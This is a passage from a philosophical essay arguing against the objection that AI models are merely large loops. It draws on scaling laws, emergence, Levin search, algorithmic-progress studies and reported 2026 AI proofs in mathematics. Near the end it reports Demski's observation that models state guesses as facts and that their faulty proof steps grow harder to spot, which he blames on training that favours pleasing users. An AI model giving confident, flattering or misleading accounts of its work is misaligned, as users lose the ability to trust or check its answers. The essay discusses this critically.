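David Chalmers suggests testing whether a dispute is verbal by dropping the disputed word and seeing whether the two sides still disagree. Suppose that Larson and Chen, who thinks current models have human-level intelligence, stop using the words "intelligent" and "automation". They can both accept that an agent runs in a loop, that developers trained it on an enormous amount of text, and that it solved games nobody had explained to it. Much of their disagreement then disappears. They are both right if Larson means that the agent is an algorithm and Chen means that it performs well on a wide range of tasks.

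The two sides would still disagree about some facts. One is how well such a system will do at work that is less like a game, where the goal changes halfway through and nobody can say for certain whether the result is good. Another is whether it can keep improving at a job for months, as a new employee does, or only until its notes become too long to be useful. Either side could be wrong, and neither side's expectation follows from a definition.

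Searle would still disagree with Chen too, because he could deny that a program understands anything without using the word "intelligent". Their dispute isn't verbal either, but none of the tests above could settle it.

None of the six criteria disqualifies a system for consisting of simple repeated steps, so P1 can't establish the conclusion under any of them. P3 is false if intelligence is measured by performance, because more steps can raise the score. It is partly true if intelligence is measured by efficiency, because a system that uses more practice or time to get the same result is less intelligent. But extra computation spent on learning a better method can make a system more efficient afterwards, as AlphaZero's training did for its search.

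Someone could also make the objection's first conclusion true by defining intelligence to exclude anything made of simple repeated steps. P4, the claim that matching human cognition requires intelligence, would then need separate evidence, and an agent that learns an unfamiliar game in fewer moves than most people is evidence against it.

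## What scale adds

Extra steps can raise a test score, but a defender of P3 can reply that the machine is only doing more of what it did before. This reply usually relies on an inference from parts to wholes: because multiplying two numbers takes no intelligence, a trillion multiplications take none either.

### From parts to wholes

The fallacy of composition is to conclude that a whole has or lacks a property merely because each of its parts does. Some properties, which the philosopher Nelson Goodman called "expansive", do always carry over from the parts to the whole. If every part of a thing is visible, for example, the thing is visible too. An example from the website Fallacy Files of a property that doesn't carry over is invisibility, since all visible objects consist of atoms too small to see.

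P3 requires the lack of intelligence to be expansive, and brains are the clearest evidence that it isn't. A human brain has about 86 billion neurons, each of which fires or doesn't depending on the signals it receives. The brain can understand English, though nobody thinks any single neuron does. Someone who believes that an immaterial soul is what understands English could reject this example, but their objection to AI would then be that computers have no souls, not that they run loops.

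Neurons show only that the inference is unreliable. A billion bricks are no cleverer than one brick, and program steps might be like bricks.

Philip Anderson's *More Is Different* (1972) describes physical systems that gain new properties as they get larger, although the laws of physics stay the same. An ammonia molecule is a pyramid, with a nitrogen atom at the top and three hydrogen atoms at the base. The nitrogen passes through the triangle of hydrogens about 30 billion times a second, turning the pyramid inside out each time. Hydrogen phosphide, which has the same shape and is twice as heavy, flips a tenth as often. Phosphorus trifluoride is heavier still, and when Anderson wrote, chemists had not observed it flipping at any measurable rate. Sugar molecules have about 40 atoms, and the ones that living things make all spiral the same way and never flip. The same quantum mechanics applies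 to all of these molecules, but only the larger ones have a lasting shape.

Anderson accepted that the behaviour of everything follows from a few fundamental laws, but he denied that knowing the laws is enough to work out the behaviour. Some metals lose all electrical resistance when they are cold enough, and physicists took 30 years to explain this after they knew every law they needed. Anyone who inspects a single multiplication and finds nothing intelligent in it is in a similar position. However, Anderson warned that there may be no useful parallel between his cases and the complexity of living things or cultures. His examples of molecules show that P3 is false as a general claim about quantity, but they are not evidence about programs.

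### Organisation and quantity

A careful objector will answer that organisation makes the difference, not quantity. *The fallacies of Composition and Division Revisited* distinguishes whether a property is relative from whether it depends on structure. Lightness is relative, so enough light parts make a heavy machine. Keeping time depends on structure, so a bag of watch parts can't do it, however many parts it holds.

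Intelligence, like keeping time, seems to depend more on what the parts do than on how many there are. An elephant has about 257 billion neurons, three times as many as a person, but nearly all of them are in the cerebellum, which mainly coordinates movement. In the Churchlands' thought experiment, a man in a dark room pumps a magnet too slowly to produce visible light, and a million men pumping at that speed wouldn't produce any either.

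The objector is right about this, but the answer is inconsistent with the version of P3 that the argument needs, which is that *no* arrangement of simple steps is intelligent. If organisation is what matters, we have to ask whether and how a program could get the right organisation. Repetition can produce organisation through training. The small network that Nanda and colleagues studied first stored answers, and more rounds of the same training loop led it to work them out instead.

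### A loop that tries every program

A loop that learns nothing from one round to the next shows what quantity adds by itself. The limiting case is the search method Leonid Levin described in the 1970s, which Achille and Soatto use to measure the value of learning.

*Algorithmic Information Theory*, an introduction to the field, explains the idea with two methods for solving the same problem. If nobody knows which is faster, a computer can alternate between them and stop when either one finishes. This takes at most twice as long as the faster method would take alone. Levin's search does the same with every possible program, and gives shorter programs more time. In outline, following *A Variation of Levin Search for All Well-Defined Problems* (2017):

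```
t = 2
repeat until an answer passes the check:
    for each program p of at most log2(t) bits:
        run p for t / 2^(length of p) steps
        check any answer it gives
    t = 2 * t
```

The check is necessary because most programs output nonsense or never stop. Each extra bit of length halves a program's share of the time, which gives the factor of about 2^ℓ for a program of ℓ bits. This factor is constant across problem sizes, so it is the same for a timetable with ten trains as for one with ten thousand. Levin stated the theorem in *Universal Sequential Search Problems* (1973), but according to *Levin's Great Discoveries* (2011), he gave no indication of how to do it.

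A loop of six lines can, in principle, solve any problem whose answers a computer can quickly check, within a constant factor of the fastest possible method. It would eventually find a proof of any theorem that has one. Marcus Hutter (2002), in *The Fastest and Shortest Algorithm for All Well-Defined Problems*, removed the need for checkable answers by also searching through proofs that programs are correct. Apart from a fixed start-up time that Hutter calls "tremendous", his method is at most about five times slower than the fastest program that provably solves the problem and has a provable, easily computed time limit. Being a simple loop therefore doesn't by itself prevent a system from solving such problems.

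The loop is useless for all but the shortest programs. A 200-bit program is as long as 25 characters of text, but 2^200 is about 10^60, so if the program took one second to run, the search could take 10^60 seconds. The universe is only about 4 × 10^17 seconds old. Faster hardware hardly helps, because doubling the speed lets the loop find a program only one bit longer in the same time, and a computer a million times faster adds only about 20 bits. P3 is very nearly true of this loop. Soatto's remark that models become less insightful as they grow also fits this extreme case better than it fits any real model.

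Levin isn't convinced the constant has to be so large. In *How do humans succeed in tasks like proving Fermat's Theorem* (2022), Levin observes that human brains evolved for "jumping in trees" but people prove deep theorems, and infers that people must have efficient and fairly universal ways of guessing built in. Every bit a programming language wastes doubles the search time, and Levin suspects that brains have something like a language that wastes very few. Levin calls this "just a feeling", and it is an open question whether such an efficient general method exists.

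Experience can also supply shortcuts. Jürgen Schmidhuber's *Optimal Ordered Problem Solver* reuses parts of programs that solved earlier problems. After practising on a simple pattern of symbols, it learned to solve the Towers of Hanoi, a puzzle about moving discs between pegs. The reuse made its search about 1,000 times faster, a gain of roughly ten bits.

Other shortcuts come from accepting an imperfect answer. Gwern Branwen's *Complexity no Bar to AI* gives the example of finding a short route through 1,904,711 of the world's cities. The number of possible routes has more than 11 million digits, so nobody could try them all, but researchers found a route within 0.05% of the shortest possible length. Whether more computation helps depends on whether the method can use such shortcuts.

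### Scaling laws

Training is supposed to find shortcuts, and researchers have measured how much it improves with size. They usually measure loss, the error −log p from Karpathy's program averaged over tokens. In 2020 Jared Kaplan and colleagues at OpenAI found that loss falls smoothly and predictably as models, data and computation grow, a relationship called a scaling law.

The best-known scaling law comes from Jordan Hoffmann and colleagues at DeepMind, who trained more than 400 models in 2022 and fitted this formula:

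```
loss = 1.69 + 406.4 / N^0.34 + 410.7 / D^0.28
```

N is the number of parameters and D is the number of training tokens. The 1.69 is loss that no model could remove, because text is partly unpredictable. The other terms are the penalties for having a finite model and finite data. DeepMind had already trained a model called Gopher, and the researchers used about the same amount of computation to train Chinchilla, which had a quarter of the parameters and almost five times the data:

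```
Gopher      (N = 280 billion, D = 300 billion):   1.69 + 0.052 + 0.251 = 1.99
Chinchilla  (N = 70 billion,  D = 1.4 trillion):  1.69 + 0.083 + 0.163 = 1.94
```

The smaller model outperformed Gopher mainly because Gopher was trained on too little data. Kaplan's team had recommended spending most extra computation on larger models. Gundlach, Fogelson and colleagues (2025) explain in *On the Origin of Algorithmic Progress in AI* that later researchers traced this mistake to the small size of the models in the 2020 experiments, a parameter count that left some out, and a poorly chosen training setting.

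Researchers have since revised the Chinchilla formula as well. In 2024 Tamay Besiroglu and colleagues recovered the data from a graph in the paper and found that the published numbers fitted it badly. Their fit raised the irreducible loss to 1.82 and the exponents to 0.35 and 0.37, and it agreed better with Hoffmann's advice to use about 20 tokens per parameter. Such exponents also vary between studies. Gundlach and colleagues report that the exponent relating loss to computation was 0.154 in Hoffmann's work but between 0.092 and 0.106 in a later study that used different data and a different way of dividing text into tokens.

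Developers no longer follow the advice to train on 20 tokens per parameter, because it minimises only the cost of training. A smaller model trained on more data is cheaper to run. Meta trained the smallest Llama 3 model on almost 1,900 tokens per parameter, and *Pretraining progress is mostly data* (Dwarkesh Patel and Han, 2026) says that leading models get up to 100 times the Chinchilla amount of data for their size.

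By the 2022 formula, making both the model and the data ten times larger takes 100 times the computation and only about halves the two penalties. A defender of P3 might say that getting slightly better predictions from far more computation is what one would expect of a larger for loop.

Loss is an average over every token, though, and most tokens have little to do with any particular skill. Suppose that one token in every thousand is the answer to a sum. If a model goes from giving those answers a probability of 1% to giving them 99%, it has learned arithmetic, but its average loss falls by less than 0.005, under a tenth of the gap between Gopher and Chinchilla. A model could achieve the same reduction by getting slightly better at guessing people's surnames. Scaling laws therefore predict that a larger model will have a lower loss, but not what it will be able to do. By the formula, Gopher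 gave the correct next token a typical probability of about 13.6% and Chinchilla about 14.4%, but on MMLU, a broad multiple-choice exam, Gopher scored 60% and Chinchilla 67.5%.

### Abilities that appear suddenly

In 2022 Jason Wei and colleagues collected examples of abilities that larger models had and smaller ones lacked. They called these abilities emergent and traced the idea to Anderson's essay. On one set of arithmetic problems, for example, the smaller versions of GPT-3 scored close to zero, but the version with 13 billion parameters did clearly better. Nobody could have predicted this improvement by extrapolating from the smaller models' scores.

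Rylan Schaeffer, Brando Miranda and Sanmi Koyejo argued in 2023 that the jumps usually came from the way researchers scored the answers. Suppose an answer has five tokens and the model has to get all of them right, each with probability p:

```
p = 0.50:   0.50^5 = 0.03
p = 0.80:   0.80^5 = 0.33
p = 0.95:   0.95^5 = 0.77
```

The model's accuracy on each token improves steadily, but its score stays near zero and then rises sharply. When Schaeffer's team gave partial credit for nearly correct answers, GPT-3's arithmetic scores improved smoothly with size. They also found that over 92% of the supposedly emergent abilities in one large collection of tests appeared under just two scoring rules, both of which gave little or no partial credit.

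Schaeffer's argument explains many of the jumps, but it doesn't support P3. Both teams agreed that the larger models could do sums that the smaller ones couldn't. They disagreed about whether the change was sudden, but a gradual change can still produce a difference in kind. Children learn to read gradually, for example, yet a child who can read is quite different from one who can't. All-or-nothing scoring is also often appropriate, since a single incorrect digit makes an invoice wrong.

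Later findings suggest that scoring is only part of the explanation. Zhengxiao Du and colleagues reported in 2024 that on some tests models did no better than chance until their loss fell below a certain threshold, even under smoother scoring rules. Models with the same loss did about equally well, whatever their size. In 2025 Rosie Zhao and colleagues trained many small networks that differed only in their random starting points. On some tasks a network either learned the method or failed, with little in between, and larger networks succeeded more often. A researcher who trained just one network of each size would see a sudden jump, even though the chance of success rose gradually with size.

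Some of these jumps may also be predictable. Charlie Snell and colleagues found in 2024 that giving small models extra training on a task makes the ability to do it appear at a smaller scale. By measuring this shift, they could sometimes predict whether the ability would appear in a model trained with up to four times as much computation.

### Has AI only grown larger?

The for-loop objection treats progress in AI as the result of more computation alone. Several research groups have tried to measure how much of that progress came from computation and how much from better methods. In 2024, Epoch AI's *Algorithmic progress in language models* estimated that better algorithms had contributed about half as much as growing computation.

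In *Is there "Secret Sauce" in Large Language Model Development?*, Mertens, Fischl-Lanzoni and Thompson (2026) compared 809 models from October 2022 to March 2025 on a harder version of MMLU. They attribute 80–90% of the best models' performance to the amount of computation used in training, a larger share than in earlier work. Between the first and last parts of that period, the computation used to train the top-scoring model grew almost 5,000-fold, while methods that spread through the whole field reduced the computation needed for a given performance by a factor of only 7.5.

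This is good evidence that the for loop has become larger, though the growth figure partly depends on an estimate because OpenAI has not published the size of GPT-4.5, the last model in the comparison. It is also good evidence against P3, because training evidently used the computation much more effectively than blind search would have. With 5,000 times the computation, blind search could find programs only about 12 bits longer, which is the length of one and a half characters of text.

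Among models below the top performers, methods mattered more. Mertens and colleagues found that the computation needed to reach a fixed, modest score fell by a factor of 50 among major developers. Even models from the same company could differ in efficiency by a factor of more than 40.

Gundlach and colleagues explain why computation and methods are hard to separate. They compared transformers with LSTMs, an older kind of network that reads text one token at a time. In their small experiments, the transformer's advantage grew from about 8-fold to 29-fold as the models improved. Extrapolating to a typical computing budget for a notable model in 2023, they estimate that methods had become about 3,360 times more efficient since 2012. The switch from LSTMs to transformers and Chinchilla's better balance between model size and data account for 88% of this gain on a logarithmic scale. Both changes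 improve efficiency much more at large scale than at small scale. If this is right, scale adds more to a well-organised system than to a badly organised one, which neither P3 nor "just add computers" predicts.

*The least understood driver of AI progress*, a post from Epoch AI, points out that this extrapolation spans a factor of about 100,000, so the exact figures deserve little trust. Anson Ho, who wrote the post, estimates that the computation needed for a given ability falls about tenfold each year, but thinks anything from twofold to fiftyfold is plausible. Ho credits better data with much of the gain, partly because models had kept improving over the previous year without much growth in training computation.

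To test the role of data directly, Patel and Han took a published training recipe and a public text collection for each of several years from 2019 to 2025, and trained small models on the combinations. Better data made training 12 times more efficient, and better recipes made it 3.7 times more efficient. The experiment probably understates the recipes' contribution, because many were meant to stop very large training runs from breaking down, a problem small models rarely have.

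*The Price of Progress* (2025) estimates that the efficiency of running a model improves about threefold a year, after allowing for cheaper hardware. *The nature of LLM algorithmic progress (v2)* accepts this figure but attributes most of the improvement to distillation, in which developers train a small model to imitate a larger one. It warns against using the figure to confirm similar estimates for training.

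### Practice and longer reasoning

Most of these estimates leave out reinforcement learning, which has become one of the main sources of progress. A model attempts a problem many times, a program or another model grades the attempts, and training makes the successful ones more likely, much as Turing proposed for his child machine. Developers use this method to produce reasoning models, which write a long chain of thought before answering.

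In *Most Algorithmic Progress is Data Progress* (2025), Beren Millidge described 2022 to 2024 as largely a period of scaling up models and data, but thought new algorithms were starting to matter more, partly because reinforcement learning had begun to work. Reinforcement learning rewards successful attempts, so it needs a model that sometimes succeeds. Millidge wrote that it worked because ordinary training had made models good enough to solve some problems by themselves.

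*RL Environments and RL for Science*, by the analyst firm SemiAnalysis, claims that OpenAI built its reasoning models o1 and o3 and the GPT-5 series on the same base model, GPT-4o, and that 18 months of gains came entirely from later stages of training. OpenAI reported in 2024 that GPT-4o solved 12% of the problems in an American mathematics competition and o1 solved 74%. If SemiAnalysis is right, none of that difference came from a larger base model. Gundlach and colleagues cite an estimate that the move to reasoning models improved performance about as much as a tenfold increase in initial training would have, although the models cost more to run.

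Scale still matters, since reinforcement learning and long answers both use a lot of computation. But more initial training gives a model more text to predict, while reinforcement learning lets it practise solving problems. Calling both "more repetition" uses the phrase so broadly that it would also cover a student who moves on from reading textbooks to doing the exercises.

### Sutton's "Bitter Lesson"

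Richard Sutton, one of the founders of reinforcement learning, argued in his 2019 essay "The Bitter Lesson" that "general methods that leverage computation are ultimately the most effective". In his account, researchers keep building their own knowledge of a problem into their programs, which helps at first, but methods that improve with more computation eventually overtake these programs. He named search and learning as the two such methods. One of his examples is Deep Blue, which relied on massive search while many researchers were trying to capture how people understand chess.

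Sutton's lesson is about which methods to scale up, though people sometimes read the essay as saying that only computation matters. Computation alone is not enough, since Levin's search is as general as a method can be and can use any amount of computation, but still gets almost nowhere. Sutton's lesson therefore contradicts P3 but also supports the objector's point about organisation.

In September 2025 Sutton told Patel in an interview that language models may not be an example of the bitter lesson. They use enormous amounts of computation but also depend on human knowledge, in the form of text that people wrote. Sutton argued that such a model learns what a person would say, not what will happen, has no real goal, and doesn't keep learning from experience while in use. Sutton expected systems that learn mainly from experience to overtake language models, which would be another case of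 the lesson.

Part of this criticism does not apply to reinforcement learning. When a model writes a program and a computer tests it, the result depends on whether the program works, not on what a person would have written. Patel and Han say that many of the gains of the past two years came from such training. Sutton's complaint that models don't learn while in use is stronger, because most models' parameters stay fixed after training, and an agent's notes only partly make up for that.

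Sutton's doubts are about language models, not computation, so they don't support the for-loop objection. In the same interview, he endorsed the computer scientist John McCarthy's definition of intelligence as the computational part of the ability to achieve goals. By that definition, an intelligent system has to compute something, and being made of simple steps doesn't disqualify it.

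## Whether these systems produce anything new

Sutton complained that language models depend on text that people wrote. Some critics go further and say that a machine can only rearrange what people put into it. If they are right, P3 holds, because more repetition would produce more rearrangements but never a new idea.

### Conjecture and the finite board

The fullest form of this claim draws on the philosopher Karl Popper and the physicist David Deutsch. Popper held that knowledge grows when people notice a problem, guess at a solution and then look for what is wrong with the guess, not when they accumulate observations. Deutsch adds that the best guesses are explanations that are hard to vary. In a Greek myth, the grief of the goddess Demeter causes winter, but a different god with a different grievance would explain winter just as well. The tilt of the Earth's axis also explains winter,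 but nobody can change the details so freely, because the same tilt must also explain why Australia has summer in December.

*AGI Isn’t Close*, another entry for the 2022 forecasting prize, applies these ideas to computers. Its argument comes to this:

D1. People create knowledge by guessing explanations and criticising them.

D2. A program only finds efficient ways to act within a finite setting, whose rules people supply.

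D3. Reality is not a finite setting. It keeps presenting new problems, with pieces and rules that nobody has seen before.

Therefore, programs do not create knowledge, and more speed and memory will not change that.

The essay's main example is AlphaZero, which found efficient ways to win at chess, a game that people invented and that is played on a board with 64 squares. The essay compares reality to a poker game in which new cards keep turning up, such as a 7 of mushrooms, and describes computers as "trapped within the knowledge which people have already created." It accepts that a computer can simulate any physical process, including a brain, and expects people to program a real thinker once they understand creativity.

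D2 conflicts with the essay's own account of knowledge. The essay defines knowledge as information that has causal power, and its first example is genes, which gain knowledge through replication, variation and selection. It calls this "a mindless process". So mindless repetition can create knowledge, and we need another reason to think it can't in a computer. One reader objected that nobody programmed AlphaZero's knowledge of chess into it, and that it learned by playing. The author replied that AlphaZero only uncovered efficiencies, which people could then turn into knowledge. But a move that wins games has causal power whether or not anyone studies it, so it fits the essay's definition without that further step.

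A follower of Deutsch could retreat to the better position that only minds create *explanations*. This allows for both genes and AlphaZero, and still implies that programs will do badly wherever success requires a new idea about why something is true.

### New to whom?

A result can be new to the world or only new to the system that produces it, as when a child works out that the order of addition doesn't matter. In *Do confident short timelines make sense?*, a 2025 dialogue with Abram Demski, Tsvi calls an idea "originary" if someone reaches it independently rather than copying it. For example, children mostly form the concept of a chair for themselves and attach the word to it later. An idea that is new to the world has to be originary, but an originary idea may be centuries old. Tsvi thinks general intelligence requires the ability to gain ideas this way, and that language models don't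 have it.

Demski agreed that the models of the time were poor at novel tasks. They could discuss category theory, an abstract branch of mathematics, at the level of a textbook, but made basic mistakes when a question differed from the textbook examples. When asked to prove a new theorem, they tended to produce a plausible argument that assumed its conclusion.

One way to test for original ideas is to set problems whose answers exist but aren't public. In February 2026, a group of mathematicians did this with First Proof, a set of ten research problems they had solved without publishing the solutions. Harvey (2026) writes in *OpenAI Just Solved 5 of 10 ‘Impossible’ Math Problems* that none of the problems had ever appeared on the internet. Harvey credits OpenAI with five solutions, while Anthropic (2026) says OpenAI claimed six. These solutions weren't new to the world, but the model can't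 have copied them.

Novelty alone isn't evidence of intelligence, because Levin's search would eventually print proofs that nobody had seen, without any insight. A new text can also contain old ideas. In 2026 a team of Claude agents wrote a computer-checked proof of Fermat's Last Theorem in just under two weeks, but Anthropic says the proof's plan closely followed the one Andrew Wiles had found in the 1990s.

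A theorem can be new even though it follows from known axioms. Turing identified the mistake of assuming that anyone who knows the premises also knows their consequences. Demski reports a suggestion that language models might reach the "deductive closure" of human knowledge, meaning everything that follows from some combination of what people know. If deriving those consequences counts as mere rearrangement, then so do Euclid's proofs.

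### An operator with no invariant subspace

A problem about infinite-dimensional space is a good test, because mathematicians had worked on it since the 1930s and the record of Claude's contribution is unusually clear.

A linear operator turns each vector into another while preserving addition and scaling. A subspace is invariant if the operator never moves a vector out of it. For example, a rotation of ordinary space leaves its axis in place. Every linear operator on a space with finitely many dimensions and complex coordinates has an invariant line. Mathematicians use this fact to break complicated operators into simpler ones.

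Infinitely many dimensions make this harder. The vectors of the Hilbert space ℓ² are endless lists of complex numbers whose squared sizes have a finite sum. One operator on this space shifts each list to the right:

```
(x1, x2, x3, ...)  →  (0, x1, x2, ...)
```

This operator has no invariant line. A vector on such a line would have to become a multiple of itself when shifted, which forces its entries to be zero, one after another. But it does have larger invariant subspaces, such as the set of all lists that begin with zero. The invariant subspace problem is whether every bounded operator on ℓ² has a closed invariant subspace other than the zero vector alone and the whole space. An operator is bounded if there is a limit to how much it stretches any vector. A subspace is closed if it contains every vector that its members approach.

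Repeatedly applying the operator T to a nonzero vector x gives the sequence x, Tx, T²x and so on. The linear combinations of these vectors and their limits form a closed invariant subspace. If T has only the two trivial closed invariant subspaces, then for every nonzero x these combinations come arbitrarily close to every vector in the space.

*¿Ha resuelto una inteligencia artificial el problema del subespacio invariante?* (2026), a post on the Spanish mathematics blog Matemáticas y sus fronteras, recounts the history of the invariant subspace problem. In 1973 Victor Lomonosov proved that a large class of operators have invariant subspaces. In the 1980s Per Enflo and Charles Read found operators without any, but on Banach spaces, which are more general than Hilbert spaces. Eva Gallardo and Carl Cowen announced in 2013 that every operator on a Hilbert space has one, then withdrew the paper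 after a gap turned up. Enflo and Charles Neville each argued for the same answer in 2023. In November 2026 *Universal operators on Banach spaces* (2026) still described the problem as open.

On 2 December Anthropic posted a five-page paper, with Claude as its author, proving that not every operator on ℓ² has an invariant subspace. The proof constructs an operator as the limit of a sequence of simpler ones. Each of these extends a nilpotent operator on a finite-dimensional space, and the spaces grow along the sequence. A nilpotent operator turns everything into zero when applied enough times. For example, shifting a list of three numbers is nilpotent, because after three shifts they have all dropped off the end. Every operator in the sequence has an invariant subspace, but the limit has none. The proof establishes this by contradiction.

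Claude didn't start from nothing. In October an OpenAI model had built an operator with no *hyperinvariant* subspace, which is a subspace that stays in place under T and also under every operator that commutes with T. That was an easier target, because an invariant subspace needn't be hyperinvariant. The OpenAI construction separates its blocks using projections that commute with T. Any such projection, P, provides an invariant subspace, namely its range:

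```
if PT = TP, then T(Px) = P(Tx),
so T keeps every vector of the form Px within the range of P
```

Claude read this construction on 5 November, while working on the problem. Antipov (2026) writes in *5 страниц против столетия исследований* that Claude borrowed the general idea of building from blocks but found another way for them to interact. It coupled copies of the same block through small perturbations, so it didn't need the projections that had left invariant subspaces behind.

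An internal research model had the proof by 14 November. Anthropic's researchers then read it, confirmed it and helped Claude improve the writing. A Lean version of the proof contains no unproved steps and uses only Lean's three standard axioms.

Lean can't check that a formal statement means what people take it to mean, so somebody has to read it. *GCY's audit of Anthropic's claimed counterexample to the invariant subspace problem* (Go Check Yourself, 2026) did this and confirmed that the statement concerns Hilbert spaces, not merely Banach spaces. The auditors also rebuilt the proof and ran it through three separate checkers. When they deleted the condition that the subspace be closed, the proof failed, as it should, because without that condition the linear combinations of x, Tx, T²x and so on always form an invariant subspace.

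This result is new to the world and contradicts the latest published attempts, so Claude can't have found the answer in its training text. It is less clear how much of the method was Claude's own, since it adapted a construction from another language model, though mathematicians often adapt each other's constructions too.

### Matrices, spheres and prime numbers

Other results from the same months were at least as surprising to specialists. The schoolbook method for multiplying two n-by-n matrices takes about n³ operations, so doubling n multiplies the work by 8. Volker Strassen reduced this factor to 7 in 1969 by multiplying 2-by-2 matrices with seven multiplications instead of eight, as Faisal (2026) recounts in *OpenAI Claims It Has Proved the Exact Limit of Matrix Multiplication*. Many researchers hoped to reduce the factor to almost 4, which would make multiplying matrices nearly as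 fast as writing them out.

OpenAI's internal model proved that the factor is 2^(9/4), or about 4.76. Its October paper showed that methods this fast exist, and Rafael Pass then published an independent proof. The paper of 24 November, with the exponent formalised in Lean, showed that no method can be faster. According to 凤凰网's *矩阵乘法难题被AI破解？* (2026), any method needs at least n^(9/4)/2 multiplications or divisions, not counting multiplications by fixed numbers. The result refutes the long-standing conjecture that the exponent is 2, which Maier (2026) describes in *Matrix Multiplication Has an Exponent of 9/4, OpenAI Claims, and Not 2*, so the model was not just repeating expert opinion.

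The Riemann hypothesis, from 1859, says that all the points where a certain function equals zero, apart from some well-understood ones, lie on a single line. These points govern how the prime numbers are spread out. In August Anthropic announced that Claude had raised the proportion proven to lie on the line from 41.6% to 67.2%, mainly by combining published results that nobody had put together. In November Levent Alpöge, a mathematician at Anthropic, proved the whole hypothesis with Claude. Because they worked on it together, this proof is weaker evidence of what a model can do by itself than the invariant subspace result is.

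Loupia (2026), in *Claude aide un chercheur à proposer une preuve de l'hypothèse de Riemann*, reported that several specialists had run the proposed proof of the Riemann hypothesis through a checker without finding an error, but that none of them had understood it yet. Deutsch argues that good explanations are hard to vary, and proofs are very hard to vary because changing one step usually ruins them. But nobody can use this proof to explain why the hypothesis is true until someone understands it.

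The same complaint came up in August, when Alpöge and Claude settled an old question about the six-dimensional sphere in a paper of nearly 100 pages. The geometer Mohammed Abouzaid told Quanta Magazine that it was "so poorly written". The complaint doesn't apply to every machine proof. The mathematician Cătălin Badea understood the argument about Claude's operator well enough to publish a walkthrough within days.

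### Search plus a checker

A critic might say that these models merely try things until a checker accepts one. They do search. Claude proposed 650 ideas in its first session looking for the August result about the Riemann hypothesis, and all of them failed.

These systems don't search blindly. The source file of the invariant subspace paper is 22,064 characters long. At Shannon's rate of one bit per character, there are about 10^6,600 plausible texts of that length. Many of them may express a correct proof in different words, but a program that tried them one by one would have no realistic chance of finding one. By contrast, Channel Insider's *OpenAI Says Unreleased Astra Model Advanced 10 Long-Standing Math Problems* reports that generating ten solutions that OpenAI released in August cost about $2,000. For the larger October collection, the results that OpenAI selected took an average of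 about three hours of computing each. The checker only rejects bad proofs, so checking doesn't account for how few attempts the model needed.

"Search plus a checker" is also an odd criticism for a Popperian to make, because Popper thought all knowledge grows by guessing and then eliminating errors. People who admire a mathematician's insight don't usually see the notebooks full of failed attempts, and McDermott made the same point about grandmasters.

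A Popperian can answer that people criticise a guess by understanding what is wrong with it, while a proof checker only rejects it. That is true of the checker, but the model has to decide what to try next. Claude replaced exactly the part of OpenAI's construction that left invariant subspaces behind. If a student had made that change, we would say the student had understood what was wrong with the earlier version.

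In early 2026, Claude Opus 4.6 solved an open problem that Donald Knuth, who wrote the classic reference work on algorithms, had been working on for several weeks. Willison (2026) quotes Knuth as saying that he would have to revise his opinions about generative AI. Knuth called the result an advance in "automatic deduction and creative problem solving", so he evidently thought that an automatic process could be creative.

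### The Tower of Hanoi

The best-known evidence on the other side is a paper from Apple, *The Illusion of Thinking*, which Parshin Shojaee, Iman Mirzadeh and colleagues published in June 2025. They gave reasoning models puzzles that they could make gradually harder. In the Tower of Hanoi, the player moves a stack of disks from one peg to another, one disk at a time, using a third peg as a spare and never putting a larger disk on a smaller one. To move n disks, you move the top n − 1 out of the way, move the largest, and then move the others back on top of it. The shortest solution therefore doubles, plus one, with each extra disk, which makes 2^n − 1 moves:

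| Disks | Moves |
|---|---|
| 3 | 7 |
| 8 | 255 |
| 10 | 1,023 |
| 15 | 32,767 |
| 20 | 1,048,575 |

The models handled small stacks well but failed every time once the stack reached about ten disks. As stacks neared that size, the models wrote shorter chains of thought, although they had room for longer ones. Including the method in the prompt made little difference. Shojaee's team concluded that the models' reasoning fails beyond a certain complexity.

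Alex Lawsen replied within days in *The Illusion of the Illusion of Thinking*, which he later said he had written partly as a joke and which contained mistakes of its own. His main objection was that the models had to print every move and could produce only a limited number of tokens. This is right for the largest stacks. At ten tokens per move, 15 disks take about 330,000 tokens, and Apple's limit was 64,000. But ten disks take only about 10,000, so the limit doesn't explain the failures there. Lawsen got a better result when he asked the models for a program that would print the moves. They wrote correct ones for 15 disks. He also pointed out that some of Apple's river-crossing puzzles had no solution.

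Small slips probably explain much of the rest. Suppose that a model gets each move right with a probability of 0.999, and that its mistakes are independent:

```
 8 disks:   0.999^255     = 0.77
10 disks:   0.999^1,023   = 0.36
15 disks:   0.999^32,767  ≈ 6 × 10^-15
```

The score collapses, as it did under the all-or-nothing scoring that Schaeffer's team criticised. This doesn't fully explain the results, because the models also wrote less as the puzzles got harder. In July 2025 Iñaki Dellibarda Varela and colleagues let models solve the Tower of Hanoi a few moves at a time, and they still had trouble from about eight disks. But the models could handle river crossings with more than 100 pairs of travellers when a solution existed.

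Later that year Elliot Meyerson and colleagues had a language model solve the puzzle with 20 disks, making all 1,048,575 moves without an error. They asked for one move at a time and repeated each request until one answer led by k votes. If a single answer is right with probability p and there is only one likely wrong answer, the wrong one wins with probability about ((1 − p)/p)^k. For p = 0.999 and k = 3, that is about one in a billion. Without the repetition, the system would almost certainly have failed. But the researchers supplied the strategy, so the result shows that a model can carry out a long plan but doesn't show whether it can find one.

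The Apple results are awkward for the for-loop objection in any case. A for loop can solve the Tower of Hanoi. On every odd move it shifts the smallest disk to the next peg, always in the same direction, and on every even move it makes the only legal move that leaves the smallest disk alone. So the models failed at mindless repetition, which they should be good at if they are only larger for loops. A person writing out 1,023 moves by hand would probably make a mistake too.

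### Altered questions and confident guesses

Slight changes to a familiar question can also lead models to wrong answers. In 2024 Mirzadeh and colleagues added irrelevant details to school arithmetic problems. In one, Oliver picks 44 kiwis on Friday, 58 on Saturday and twice Friday's number on Sunday, but five of Sunday's kiwis are smaller than average. The total is 190, but some models subtracted the five small kiwis and answered 185. The accuracy of OpenAI's o1-preview, one of the best models at the time, fell by 17.5 percentage points on problems of this type.

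One would expect this from a system that had partly learned which operations usually go with which phrases. It is good evidence that those models sometimes rearranged familiar solutions without following the question, but poor evidence about the much stronger models of late 2026. The researchers also didn't check how many people would be misled by the detail about the kiwis.

Confident guessing is another weakness. In the 2025 dialogue with Tsvi, Demski wrote that models tried to satisfy the user's request when they should have admitted they were unsure. Demski added that in newer versions the faulty steps in their proofs only became harder to spot, and blamed training that favours doing what people ask.

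Popper would not have objected to bold guesses, but he wanted people to treat them as guesses. A model that states a guess as a fact leaves the criticism to someone else. In mathematics, a proof checker can do that job, which may be one reason these systems have produced so much there. On questions without a checker, the user may never find out that the answer was wrong. If Demski is right about the cause, developers could train models differently so that they state guesses as facts less often, and the models would still be algorithms that run in loops.

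### What people still contribute

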